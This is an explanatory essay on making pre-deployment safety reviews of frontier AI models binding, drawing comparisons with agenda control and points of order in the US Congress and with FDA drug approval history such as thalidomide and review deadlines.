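# Making pre-deployment safety review binding on AI release decisions

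## What makes a safety review binding

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current systems can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a handful of other developers train these models. Before a developer gives people access to a new model, its staff usually test it for dangerous abilities, and someone reviews the results. In most cases the developer also writes the rules for that review, employs the reviewers and decides what to do with their findings. Even a thorough review may therefore not constrain the developer's decision.

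A safety review is binding to the extent that the developer cannot release the model, or cannot release it without consequences, until the review is complete and the developer has met its conditions. Legislatures have long used such rules to delay bills. In AI the rules are recent, and developers have mostly withheld models voluntarily, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

### The stages of release

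Developers usually release a model in stages. Their own staff get it first, followed by selected testers, such as outside researchers or a few trusted customers. Paying customers then use it over the internet while the model stays on the developer's servers. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Each widening of access is a release decision, and some are harder to undo than others. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. It can cut off customers who use a hosted model, and Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) note in *How to design an AI ethics board* that hosting also lets it screen customers beforehand.

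In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divides the path a little differently, into research in sealed-off computing environments, then internal deployment to employees, then external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next, which makes the review a gate. Anthropic has also treated staff use and public release as separate decisions. In an essay covered by CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company paused the general release of new models while it improved the filters that detect misuse, and held up the full internal deployment of a model while it strengthened monitoring.

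Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often release their most advanced systems to staff first, and that outsiders know far less about how developers make those decisions than about public launches. For these systems, a review that begins only at the public launch comes after staff have already been using them, possibly for months.

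### What a review contains, and who decides

Reviewers typically want to know what harm the model could do and whether the protections around it work. Capability tests address the first question, for example by measuring how much the model helps someone attack a computer network. In safeguard tests, skilled people try to get past the model's refusals, filters and monitoring. At OpenAI, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write up the results in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges the remaining risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Besides tests, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consultation with outside experts, experience with models already in use and investigations of serious incidents as sources of evidence.

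The rules for safety reviews are usually in a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what must be in place before it proceeds. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries, and the median score was 18%.

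Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that a model at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers use thresholds to stop a release or further development, while others use them to require a further set of protections at each level.

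A more ambitious approach is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), following safety engineering, defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Scope matters for release decisions because an argument that depends on the developer watching for misuse may hold for a hosted model but fail for downloadable weights. Safety cases for AI are still immature. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called them an aspiration that it was building towards. Ziosi and colleagues also worry that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of and may therefore create false confidence.

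Stelling and colleagues found that a company's executive leadership typically makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership, for instance, can decide without the Safety Advisory Group taking part. Naver, a Korean internet company, was unusual in giving the final decision to its board of directors or the board's risk committee.

### From advice to licence

Reviewers can have very different amounts of power over a release. At the weakest, they only give advice, which the decision-maker may ignore. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI.

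Under a duty to consult, the decision-maker must seek advice but need not follow it. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, which the company has since rewritten, Anthropic committed to consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board of directors, on changes to the policy. When Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its AI ethics board, nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

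A required sign-off goes further, because the next stage must not begin until a named person or body has recorded its approval. Under the same Anthropic policy, the duties of an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer included approving relevant training and deployment decisions.

A veto is the power to stop or reverse a decision. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett and colleagues surveyed such boards in 2023 and found that only Meta's made decisions that bound the company.

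A licence is permission from a public authority, and release without it is unlawful. In the United States, for example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

A veto requires the regulator to act to stop a release, whereas a licence requires the developer to get permission first. People often confuse the two because both let an outside body say no. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would let the Department of Commerce block a model only by asking a federal judge to halt it. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. This is a stop order, because the government has to make its case against the model and the developer needs no permission to launch.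 Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that later in November 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing, with regulators able to block internal deployment as well as commercial release. On that description, regulators would gain a wider veto but not necessarily a licensing power.

### Six questions for any review

The name of a reviewing body is a poor guide to its power. Six questions do better.

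1. What triggers the review? The trigger can be a capability, an amount of computing power used in training, a date or a new group of users. Naver's framework called for evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance had grown sixfold. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which seems to exempt a dangerous ability that rival models already offer.

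2. What happens if the reviewer is silent? Under one default rule the release goes ahead, and under the other it waits. Reviewers can be silent for dull reasons, such as a missing quorum or a crowded calendar. Axon's board had two official meetings a year.

3. Who can say no, and who appoints and pays them? Employees know the company better than outsiders do, but management can disband an internal board. Schuett and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to remove members over the substance of their decisions. They also prefer indirect funding, and cite Meta, which pays several years of the Oversight Board's budget into a trust in advance.

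4. Who can override, and at what cost? An override is a decision to proceed despite a reviewer's no. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, according to the company's *Preparedness Framework*. A company could make this harder for itself. One option from Schuett and colleagues is a contract under which the board of directors may override an outside panel only with the same voting majority that the panel had.

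5. What happens if the developer skips the step? A contract can set penalties, though a financial liability is then the worst legal consequence. California law provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework. What counts as a violation is still unclear, in the view of Stelling and colleagues.

6. Who can rewrite the rule? Usually the developer can, alone. Between February and August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, although it published its reasons at length.

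### One release, reviewed twice

Suppose a developer called Tamarack plans to open its new model to paying customers on 1 March and expects $5 million a week in extra sales. Its safety framework requires that fewer than 10 in 1,000 attempts to misuse the model succeed. On 19 February, testers report that 30 in 1,000 succeed. The review panel rejects the release, and the engineers need four weeks to repair the filter, so waiting would cost $20 million in sales.

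| Question | Advisory review | Binding review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Launch to paying customers | Any new group of users, including staff |
| Silence | Launch goes ahead | Launch waits |
| Who can say no | Employees whom the chief executive picks and can remove | Outsiders with fixed terms and funding paid in advance |
| Override | Chief executive, without giving reasons | Four-fifths of the board of directors, with published reasons |
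| Skipping the step | No consequence | Contractual penalty of $30 million |
| Rewriting the rule | Chief executive, at any time | Board and panel together, with 90 days' notice |

With the advisory review, the chief executive reads the report, weighs it against $20 million and launches on 1 March. With the binding review, the model launches four weeks later with a repaired filter, unless four-fifths of the directors are willing to justify an earlier launch in public.

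Changing one answer at a time in the binding version shows which ones matter. If only a launch to paying customers triggers the review, Tamarack can offer a free "preview" to 200,000 invited testers on 1 March without a review. If the chief executive alone can override, the outcome is the same as under the advisory review. If the penalty for skipping the step is $1 million, skipping it saves $19 million, before counting damage to the company's reputation and the staff who might leave. If the chief executive can rewrite the framework, they can change the limit to 50 in 1,000 on 26 February, and the model then passes without an override.

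The other two answers would not have changed this launch, because the panel had already given its view. The default rule would decide whether the launch went ahead if the panel could not reach a view in ten days. How panel members are appointed and paid affects whether they would say no, and whether they would do so again next year.

Strengthening any single answer does little for an advisory review, although one weak answer can be enough to undo a binding one. The model in the advisory version would still go out on 1 March after any one such change. If the reviewers are independent outsiders, they can still only advise. If overriding them takes four-fifths of the board, the chief executive can still skip the review without consequence or rewrite the rule.

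### Binding on procedure and binding on substance

A review can be binding in procedure, meaning it must take place before the model moves on, or in substance, meaning the developer must obey the result. A duty to consult is binding only in procedure. OpenAI's requirement of a safety review between stages is also procedural as it stands, because it does not settle who must accept the findings. The company's *Preparedness Framework* adds a substantive rule that OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

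The word "sufficiently" is a problem because, if the leadership judges what is sufficient, a rule of substance becomes hard to distinguish from a rule of procedure. Tamarack's limit of 10 in 1,000 avoided this problem but was unrealistic. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had committed to a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. Without a number, a reviewer and an executive can disagree in good faith about whether the model has passed, and whoever settles that disagreement effectively holds the override. Outside auditors do not necessarily solve this. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the commitment to roughly annual outside reviews covered procedural compliance and explicitly excluded substantive outcomes.

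There are reasonable arguments against making a review binding on substance. Developers write thresholds for abilities that no model yet has, so some thresholds will turn out to be in the wrong place. Stelling and colleagues cite critics who argue that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, presumably because staff have reason to avoid findings that force a costly delay. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may test less carefully if they expect a board to catch their mistakes, and that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over.

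A mandatory review is useful even as procedure alone. It slows the decision and can leave a dated record of what the reviewers found and who chose to proceed, which employees, directors or a court can later use to challenge the decision. As long as developers cannot define "safe enough" in numbers, the strongest check that anyone can enforce is probably a review they cannot skip, with consequences for them if they override it.

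## Agenda control and points of order in the US Congress

Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals reach a vote, in what form and in what order. In the US Congress, committees and party leaders hold most of this power. The House of Representatives and the Senate must pass a bill in identical words before it goes to the president, and most bills never get that far because a committee does not send them to the full chamber. A member who thinks a bill on the floor breaks a procedural rule can raise a point of order, an objection that stops the bill or the offending provision unless the chamber waives the rule.

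Since the 1970s, political scientists have built simple models of agenda control that help explain how someone who cannot outvote a majority can still change the law or keep it from changing.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed the standard model of agenda control in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, with local school budgets in mind. An official proposes a level of spending, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback set in advance by law takes effect. Nobody else may propose an alternative, so voters must choose between the proposal and the fallback even if they would prefer another level.

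Suppose policy can sit anywhere on a scale from 0 to 10, and each voter prefers whatever is closest to their own ideal point. The median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, wants 5. Current law is 2 and the proposer wants 9. The median voter will accept anything up to 8, because 8 is as far from 5 as current law is and an indifferent voter is assumed to vote yes. Everyone who wants more than 5 is closer to 8 than to 2 and votes yes too. The proposer offers 8 and wins, although a majority would have preferred 5, 6 or 7.

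The proposer's success depends heavily on current law:

| Current law | Highest level the median voter accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Proposer offers 9 and gets it |
| 2 | 8 | Proposer offers 8 |
| 4 | 6 | Proposer offers 6 |
| 6 | 6 | No higher offer can win, so the law stays at 6 |

A bad fallback therefore helps the proposer. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one. They also conclude that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them. If every dollar needs voter approval, rejecting the budget would mean having no schools, and officials can use that threat to win approval for a large budget.

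The idea could be tested in Oregon, where a school district could levy a certain amount each year without a referendum, based on its 1916 spending plus 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things equal, districts with a low 1916 base would now spend more than those with a high one. For the same reason, they doubted that "zero-base budgeting", a reform then under discussion in Congress, would save money. If a programme's budget falls to zero unless Congress renews it, and most members cannot accept zero, the agency that writes the proposal gains power.

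These results rest on the strong assumptions that the proposer knows what every voter wants, everyone turns out and there is only one vote. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". But the proposer can remain powerful when there is more than one vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the proposer make a series of proposals, each adapted to the result of the last vote. Even when voters look ahead, the proposer gets its own favourite outcome, whatever the law was at the start. This requires a policy with enough parts that can be changed separately, such as the division of money among many districts, so that the proposer can keep assembling new majorities. It does not work when policy varies along a single scale, because once the law reaches 5 no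 majority will agree to leave it.

### Keeping a bill from the floor

A congressional committee can decline to send a bill to the floor, a gatekeeping power that Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay modelled in 1983. It can seldom make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because other members can usually amend its bill on the floor.

Suppose current law is still at 2 and the median member at 5, but the committee wants 1. A majority prefers 2 to 1, so the committee can't get the law lowered. If it sends any bill to the floor, members will amend it to 5, because on this scale 5 beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote. The law would then be 4 points from what the committee wants instead of 1, so the committee sends no bill and the law stays at 2.

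A committee that wants 4 would send the bill to the floor, since 5 is closer to its ideal than 2 is. But a committee that wants 3 expects the floor to go all the way to 5, which it likes less than 2. It therefore blocks the bill, even though both the committee and the majority would prefer 3 to 2.

In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) concluded that gatekeeping, the power to hold bills back, is by itself a defensive power. The committee's position is even weaker when policy has more than one dimension, because some amendment can beat almost any bill and the committee cannot be sure what the final bill will look like. A majority of the House (218 members) can also take a bill away from its committee by signing a discharge petition. Yet members seldom managed this, and the bills they freed almost never became law. Members also voted down amendments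 that a majority seemed to favour but the committee opposed. These patterns would be hard to explain if committees had only gatekeeping power.

### The second veto

One common explanation for committees' power was that members defer to other committees so that others will defer to theirs. Shepsle and Weingast thought this bargain was too vague and too tempting to break to last without enforcement. They argued that committees are powerful because they can act on a bill again after the floor has acted on it.

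When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, they can appoint a conference committee to negotiate a single text. Each chamber then votes on that text without amendments. The negotiators come mainly from the committees that wrote the bill. If a majority of either chamber's negotiators refuses to sign the agreement, the bill fails and current law stays in force.

The committee that wants 3 can now reject 5 and keep the law at 2, but it would accept anything between 2 and 4. Members who want 5 anticipate this and settle for a figure just under 4, so the committee can safely release the bill and the law changes. Some members vote against an amendment they like only to avoid a veto, although this looks like deference to the committee's expertise. The committee that wants 1 still blocks everything, because no change is acceptable to both it and the majority.

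As evidence, Shepsle and Weingast counted who sat on conference committees from 1981 to 1983. They grouped the conferences by year, chamber and type of bill. No group had more than three negotiators from outside the responsible committees, although several groups had well over 100 negotiators. They left out some very large bills, including the budget acts of 1981 and 1982. The count shows that committee members did the negotiating, but not that they could defy their own chamber.

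In *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast, 1987), Keith Krehbiel argued that committees had never held a later veto that the chamber could not get round, and that the chamber constrained them closely. A chamber can avoid a conference, for example, by accepting the other chamber's text. Shepsle and Weingast stood by their model. They acknowledged that as many as three-quarters of public laws never went to conference, but said that nearly all major bills did. Conferences have become much rarer since then, so their model now describes fewer bills.

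In *Gatekeeping* (working paper 2005, journal version 2006), Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel also questioned the first gate. They defined a gatekeeping right as the first mover's power to keep things as they are, with no one able to reverse that choice. In their models, this is inferior to giving the same person an ordinary veto at the end. For example, the committee that wants 3 keeps the law at 2 if it has only a gate, but with a final veto, both it and the majority can do better. The three also surveyed governmental institutions and found that written gatekeeping rights are "rare or nonexistent".

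Committees stop most bills. But a majority of House members can use a discharge petition to force a bill out of committee, so a House committee can block a bill partly because a majority tolerates it. Some members may agree with the committee, while others may not care enough about the bill to challenge it, or may fear for their own bills if they do.

### Procedures as a means of controlling agencies

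Congress also uses procedure to control the agencies that carry out its laws. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control*, compared this with oversight, in which politicians monitor an agency and reward or punish it for what it has done. Their follow-up, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explains why such punishment often comes too late.

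Their argument also works on the 0 to 10 scale. Suppose the House wants 4, the Senate 6 and the president 7, and they agree on a law at 5. The agency then applies it as if it were 6. The House objects, but the Senate and the president both prefer 6 to 5, and either can block a correction. If the agency goes as far as 9, all three will want to correct it. But 9 is now the status quo, and the president will refuse anything below 5. The new law will land between 5 and 7, so the House will probably not get its original deal back.

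Lawmakers who foresee this have reason to constrain the agency before it acts. They can decide who may take part in its proceedings, what evidence it must gather and who carries the burden of proof. In 1977, for example, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a fuller written record when making air pollution rules and to explain its intentions and reasons more clearly. Procedures can also make it easier for the people a law is meant to help to notice a problem and raise what McCubbins and colleagues call a "fire alarm", so that legislators do not have to watch the agency themselves.

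It is less clear that procedures steer agencies in the direction lawmakers intended. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of how Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency had to invite public comments on its draft rules. It responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to the reform's intended beneficiaries, whom the theory predicted the procedure would favour. Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways.

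### The Byrd rule

Congress also imposes procedures on itself, and some require a bill to have a particular property. The best-known example is the Senate's Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd.

Senators can usually delay a bill indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate. Budget legislation can avoid this threshold through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the American Rescue Plan of 2021, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 as recent laws that Congress passed this way. A majority party has an incentive to put the rest of its programme into such a bill, but the Byrd rule prevents this by excluding "extraneous" matter.

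The rule has six tests for whether a provision is extraneous. According to Bloomberg Government's *Budget Reconciliation*, a provision fails if it changes Social Security, falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it, or raises the deficit in years beyond the period the bill covers. It also fails if its effect on spending or revenue is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The "merely incidental" test leaves the most room for argument, since almost any policy affects the budget somehow.

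The process usually runs as follows:

1. Before the debate, staff from both parties argue over the draft in front of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on procedure. Sponsors often remove or rewrite provisions that the parliamentarian expects to fail.
2. On the floor, a senator raises a point of order against a provision.
3. A senator who wants to keep the provision can move to waive the rule, which takes 60 votes.
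4. If there is no waiver, the presiding officer rules on the objection, normally following the parliamentarian's advice.
5. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the provision comes out and the rest of the bill continues.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* calls the point of order "surgical" because it removes only the offending text. This makes the rule easier to use, since a senator can object to one paragraph without bringing down a bill that the majority has worked on for months.

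Like the second veto, the rule also applies late in the process. Gorman (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explains that senators can raise it against text negotiated by a conference committee. If they succeed, the Senate removes the extraneous matter, votes on what remains and sends it back to the House. House members therefore cannot rely on conference negotiators to get an extraneous provision through the Senate. If a House bill contains too much extraneous matter, the whole bill may lose its protection from delay.

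Senators who raise a point of order under the Byrd rule usually win. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2016) counted 70 of these points of order on reconciliation bills between 1985 and 2016, and presiding officers upheld 60 (86%) at least in part. Senators moved to waive the rule 57 times and lost 48 of those votes. The exact success rate is a little uncertain, because an older edition that covered one fewer bill counted 46 successes out of 65 (71%). The extra bill added only five points of order, so it cannot explain 14 more successes. A later count in Ballotpedia's *Uses of budget reconciliation in Congress*, limited to bills that passed both chambers, is 73 out of 83 (88%).

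None of these counts measures the rule's full effect, because they leave out provisions that sponsors dropped after hearing from the parliamentarian. Those provisions may well matter more. In February 2021, for instance, the parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage did not belong in the American Rescue Plan, and the Senate left it out of its version of the bill. The counts also give every objection equal weight. In July 2025 Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, used the rule to remove the words "One Big Beautiful Bill Act" from the bill. It became law without its official short title, but the objection changed nothing else.

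### A cost estimate for mandates

The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act is a weaker check on federal laws that require state and local governments or private businesses to do something without funding it. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* records that the final text passed the Senate 91–9 and the House 394–28, and that President Clinton signed it on 22 March 1995.

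Under the Act, when a committee sends a bill with a mandate to the floor, the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, estimates the mandate's cost. A member can raise a point of order if the committee has not published the estimate, or if the mandate would cost state and local governments more than a threshold and the bill does not provide the money. The threshold was $50 million a year in 1996 and rises with inflation.

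In the Senate, a simple majority can waive the requirement. In the House, members debate the point of order for 20 minutes and then vote on whether to consider the bill, without a ruling from the presiding officer on whether it breaks the requirement. The Congressional Research Service notes that a point of order may lead a chamber to decline to take up a bill. But a majority that wants to pass the bill will normally also want to consider it.

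House members have raised this objection dozens of times, and the House has almost always voted to go ahead with the bill. Senators have used it only a handful of times. The Act has stopped very few bills directly. It has probably had more effect before bills reach the floor, when a sponsor who sees a high estimate can shrink the mandate or add money. The estimate also gives opponents a figure from a neutral source, and the objection forces members to vote on the mandate in public. The Byrd rule is much harder to waive because doing so takes 60 votes, which the majority party rarely has on its own.

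### How a majority gets round the rules

Neither rule is enforced unless a member objects. A provision that plainly breaks the Byrd rule can therefore stay in the bill and become law with the rest of it, for example when both parties like it. The system works best against proposals that someone in the chamber strongly opposes, and offers little protection to people outside Congress whom no member cares to defend.

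In the House, the majority can also block objections in advance. Before a major bill reaches the floor, the Rules Committee, which the majority party's leaders control, writes a resolution called a special rule that sets the terms of debate. It often waives all points of order against the bill. Once a simple majority has adopted such a waiver, a member who spots a violation can't raise a point of order. To counter this, the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act lets members object to a special rule that waives the Act. That objection leads to the same 20 minutes of debate and the same majority vote, so in most cases it gains opponents only some publicity.

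The Senate majority can also take the more drastic step of changing what a rule means. When the presiding officer rules on a point of order, a senator can appeal to the full Senate, and on most questions a simple majority decides. The result becomes a precedent for later cases, even if it contradicts the written rule. On 21 November 2013 the Democratic majority ended the 60-vote requirement for closing debate on nominations this way, except for nominations to the Supreme Court. The presiding officer applied the written rule, which required three-fifths of senators, and the Senate voted 52 to 48 to overturn his ruling. On 6 April 2017 the Republican majority removed the Supreme Court exception in the same way, again by 52 votes to 48, and the Senate confirmed Neil Gorsuch the next day.

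Senate Republicans set several more precedents in 2025. In May they wanted to cancel federal waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards. They planned to use a law that allows Congress to overturn agency rules by simple majority, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that the law did not cover the waivers. Republicans put the question to a Senate vote and decided that the simple-majority procedure applied anyway. In September they overturned a ruling so that the Senate could confirm large groups of lower-ranking nominees with one vote.

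The Byrd rule is better protected, because the law also requires 60 votes to overturn a ruling on it. But that requirement could help a determined majority. If the presiding officer ignored the parliamentarian and let an extraneous provision stand, opponents would need 60 votes to reverse the decision. In June 2025 the majority got around the rule less directly, by leaving its text unchanged and choosing the numbers used to apply it. The tax cuts of 2017 were about to expire, and by the usual accounting, extending them would have added trillions of dollars to the deficit. The Republican chairman of the Budget Committee claimed the authority to measure the bill against current policy instead, as though the tax cuts were already permanent. By that measure the extension cost almost nothing, and it no longer failed the test for deficits in later years. Democrats objected, and the majority voted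 to uphold the chairman's approach.

A majority does not always use this power, partly because its members expect to be in the minority again. In January 2022, Democratic leaders tried to bypass the 60-vote requirement for a voting rights bill. Two Democratic senators, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, voted with the Republicans, and the attempt failed by 52 votes to 48.

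## Drug approval and aircraft certification

Drug companies and aircraft makers cannot bypass safety review the way a majority in Congress can usually vote to bypass a procedural requirement. New medicines need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and no American airline may carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. People who propose licensing AI models often cite both systems as precedents. The best-known problems with these systems have involved reviewers who lacked time or information, rather than companies that skipped the review.

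### When silence meant approval

In 1938, the year after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress first required a safety review of drugs before sale. Under the Act (original text reproduced in Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018), a company had to file an application with reports of its safety tests, and the application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the government acted. Officials could postpone that date in writing, but not beyond the 180th day. To refuse an application, they had to notify the company, offer it a hearing and issue an order before the application took effect.

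The default rule therefore favoured the company, because a drug went through if the reviewer did not act in time. But under the Act, officials could refuse an application without proving the drug unsafe, either because the company's tests were inadequate or because they had too little information to decide. The company thus already had the burden of proving safety in 1938. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* incorrectly states that an FDA reviewer had to prove a drug unsafe to deny an application.

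### How Frances Kelsey delayed thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA on 1 August 1960. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) quotes her recalling that the application for thalidomide reached her in early September and was, she believed, only her second. Thalidomide was a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It was already on sale in about two dozen countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, and the American applicant, Richardson-Merrell, expected quick approval.

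The 60 days that began in early September 1960 ended in early November, and even the longest postponement would have run out in March 1961. Yet UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts that Kelsey and a few colleagues held the drug back through November 1961. They did this by finding the application incomplete. Each time the company sent more material, it was in effect refiling, which restarted the 60 days. A reviewer who kept finding gaps and wrote to the company before each deadline could delay a drug much longer than the statute seemed to allow.

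Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. She thought the evidence of safety was weak, and she later learned of reports that the drug damaged patients' nerves. On 25 May 1961 she wrote to the company that it apparently knew about this damage and had not been frank about it in the application. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to birth defects, its maker withdrew it there, and the American application went no further. Kelsey's other objections had delayed approval long enough for doctors to find the link before the drug could be sold in the United States.

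Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives more than 2,500 cases in Germany and 17 in the United States. The American cases occurred partly because the 1938 Act exempted drugs that qualified experts were investigating. Richardson-Merrell used this exemption to supply thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to roughly 20,000 patients while Kelsey was still reviewing it. The imaginary developer Tamarack similarly offered a preview to 200,000 "testers".

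### The 1962 reversal

The thalidomide story revived a drug bill that had been struggling in Congress, and the bill became law on 10 October 1962. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) changed the default rule and closed much of the gap around testing.

| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| If the government does nothing | The application takes effect on the 60th day | The drug stays off the market |
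| Time for a decision | 60 days, or up to 180 with written notice | 180 days, or longer if the company agrees |
| What the company must show | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| Tests on people | Exempt if qualified experts run them | The government may require animal tests first, signed agreements with doctors and regular records |

Within the 180 days, the government must either approve the application or offer the company a hearing on whether it can be approved. If it does neither, it misses a statutory deadline, but the company still has no right to sell the drug. A company can appeal a refusal to a federal court, so a stalled application is harder to challenge than a rejected one.

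The amendments also required researchers to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent, although doctors could skip this if they judged it not feasible or against the patient's interests. These rules gave the government a say over who received a drug in trials, months or years before anyone applied to sell it.

### The cost of waiting

Under the new default rule, a slow regulator could keep a good drug from patients without rejecting it. In the early 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that new medicines tended to reach British patients first. Critics of the FDA called the American delay the "drug lag".

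They also argued that strict approval meant fewer new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number introduced each year by more than half, without much improving the drugs that did appear. He probably attributed too much of the decline to the law, since it had begun before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and two colleagues compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs relative to research spending had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, the American rules may well have made the decline steeper, but something else was also making new drugs harder to find.

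The Mercatus Center, a policy institute that generally favours lighter regulation, says that the FDA takes more than a year on average to approve a drug, after a decade or more of research, and that the process costs over $1.1 billion. Delays also continue to harm patients, but this harm is easy to overlook. Because families can often tell when a drug has injured someone, but seldom when someone would have lived if a drug had arrived two years earlier, a regulator that wants to avoid blame has reason to be slow.

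In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up drug review. Drug companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency would aim to decide most applications by a fixed date. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

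Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in the mid-2000s that the faster access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. That figure excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings, but the gap is wide enough that faster review probably did more good than harm.

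### What deadlines do to reviewers

The FDA aimed to decide 90% of drug applications on time. It had 6 months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) explains that Congress shortened the 12 months to 10 in 1997. If the FDA missed a deadline, the drug still had to wait for a decision. But the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets too often, which gave reviewers a strong reason to finish on time. If it received 30 applications in a year and 10 were difficult, it could decide only three late and still meet the 90% target. It therefore had to decide at least seven of the difficult ones by the deadline, even if reviewers needed more time.

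*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined how review deadlines affected 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate for priority drugs was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the deadlines, the approval rate in the sixth month had been low. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress moved the deadline. That shift is hard to explain except as a response to the deadline.

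It is harder to establish whether the hurry made drugs less safe. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, first reported that it did, in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

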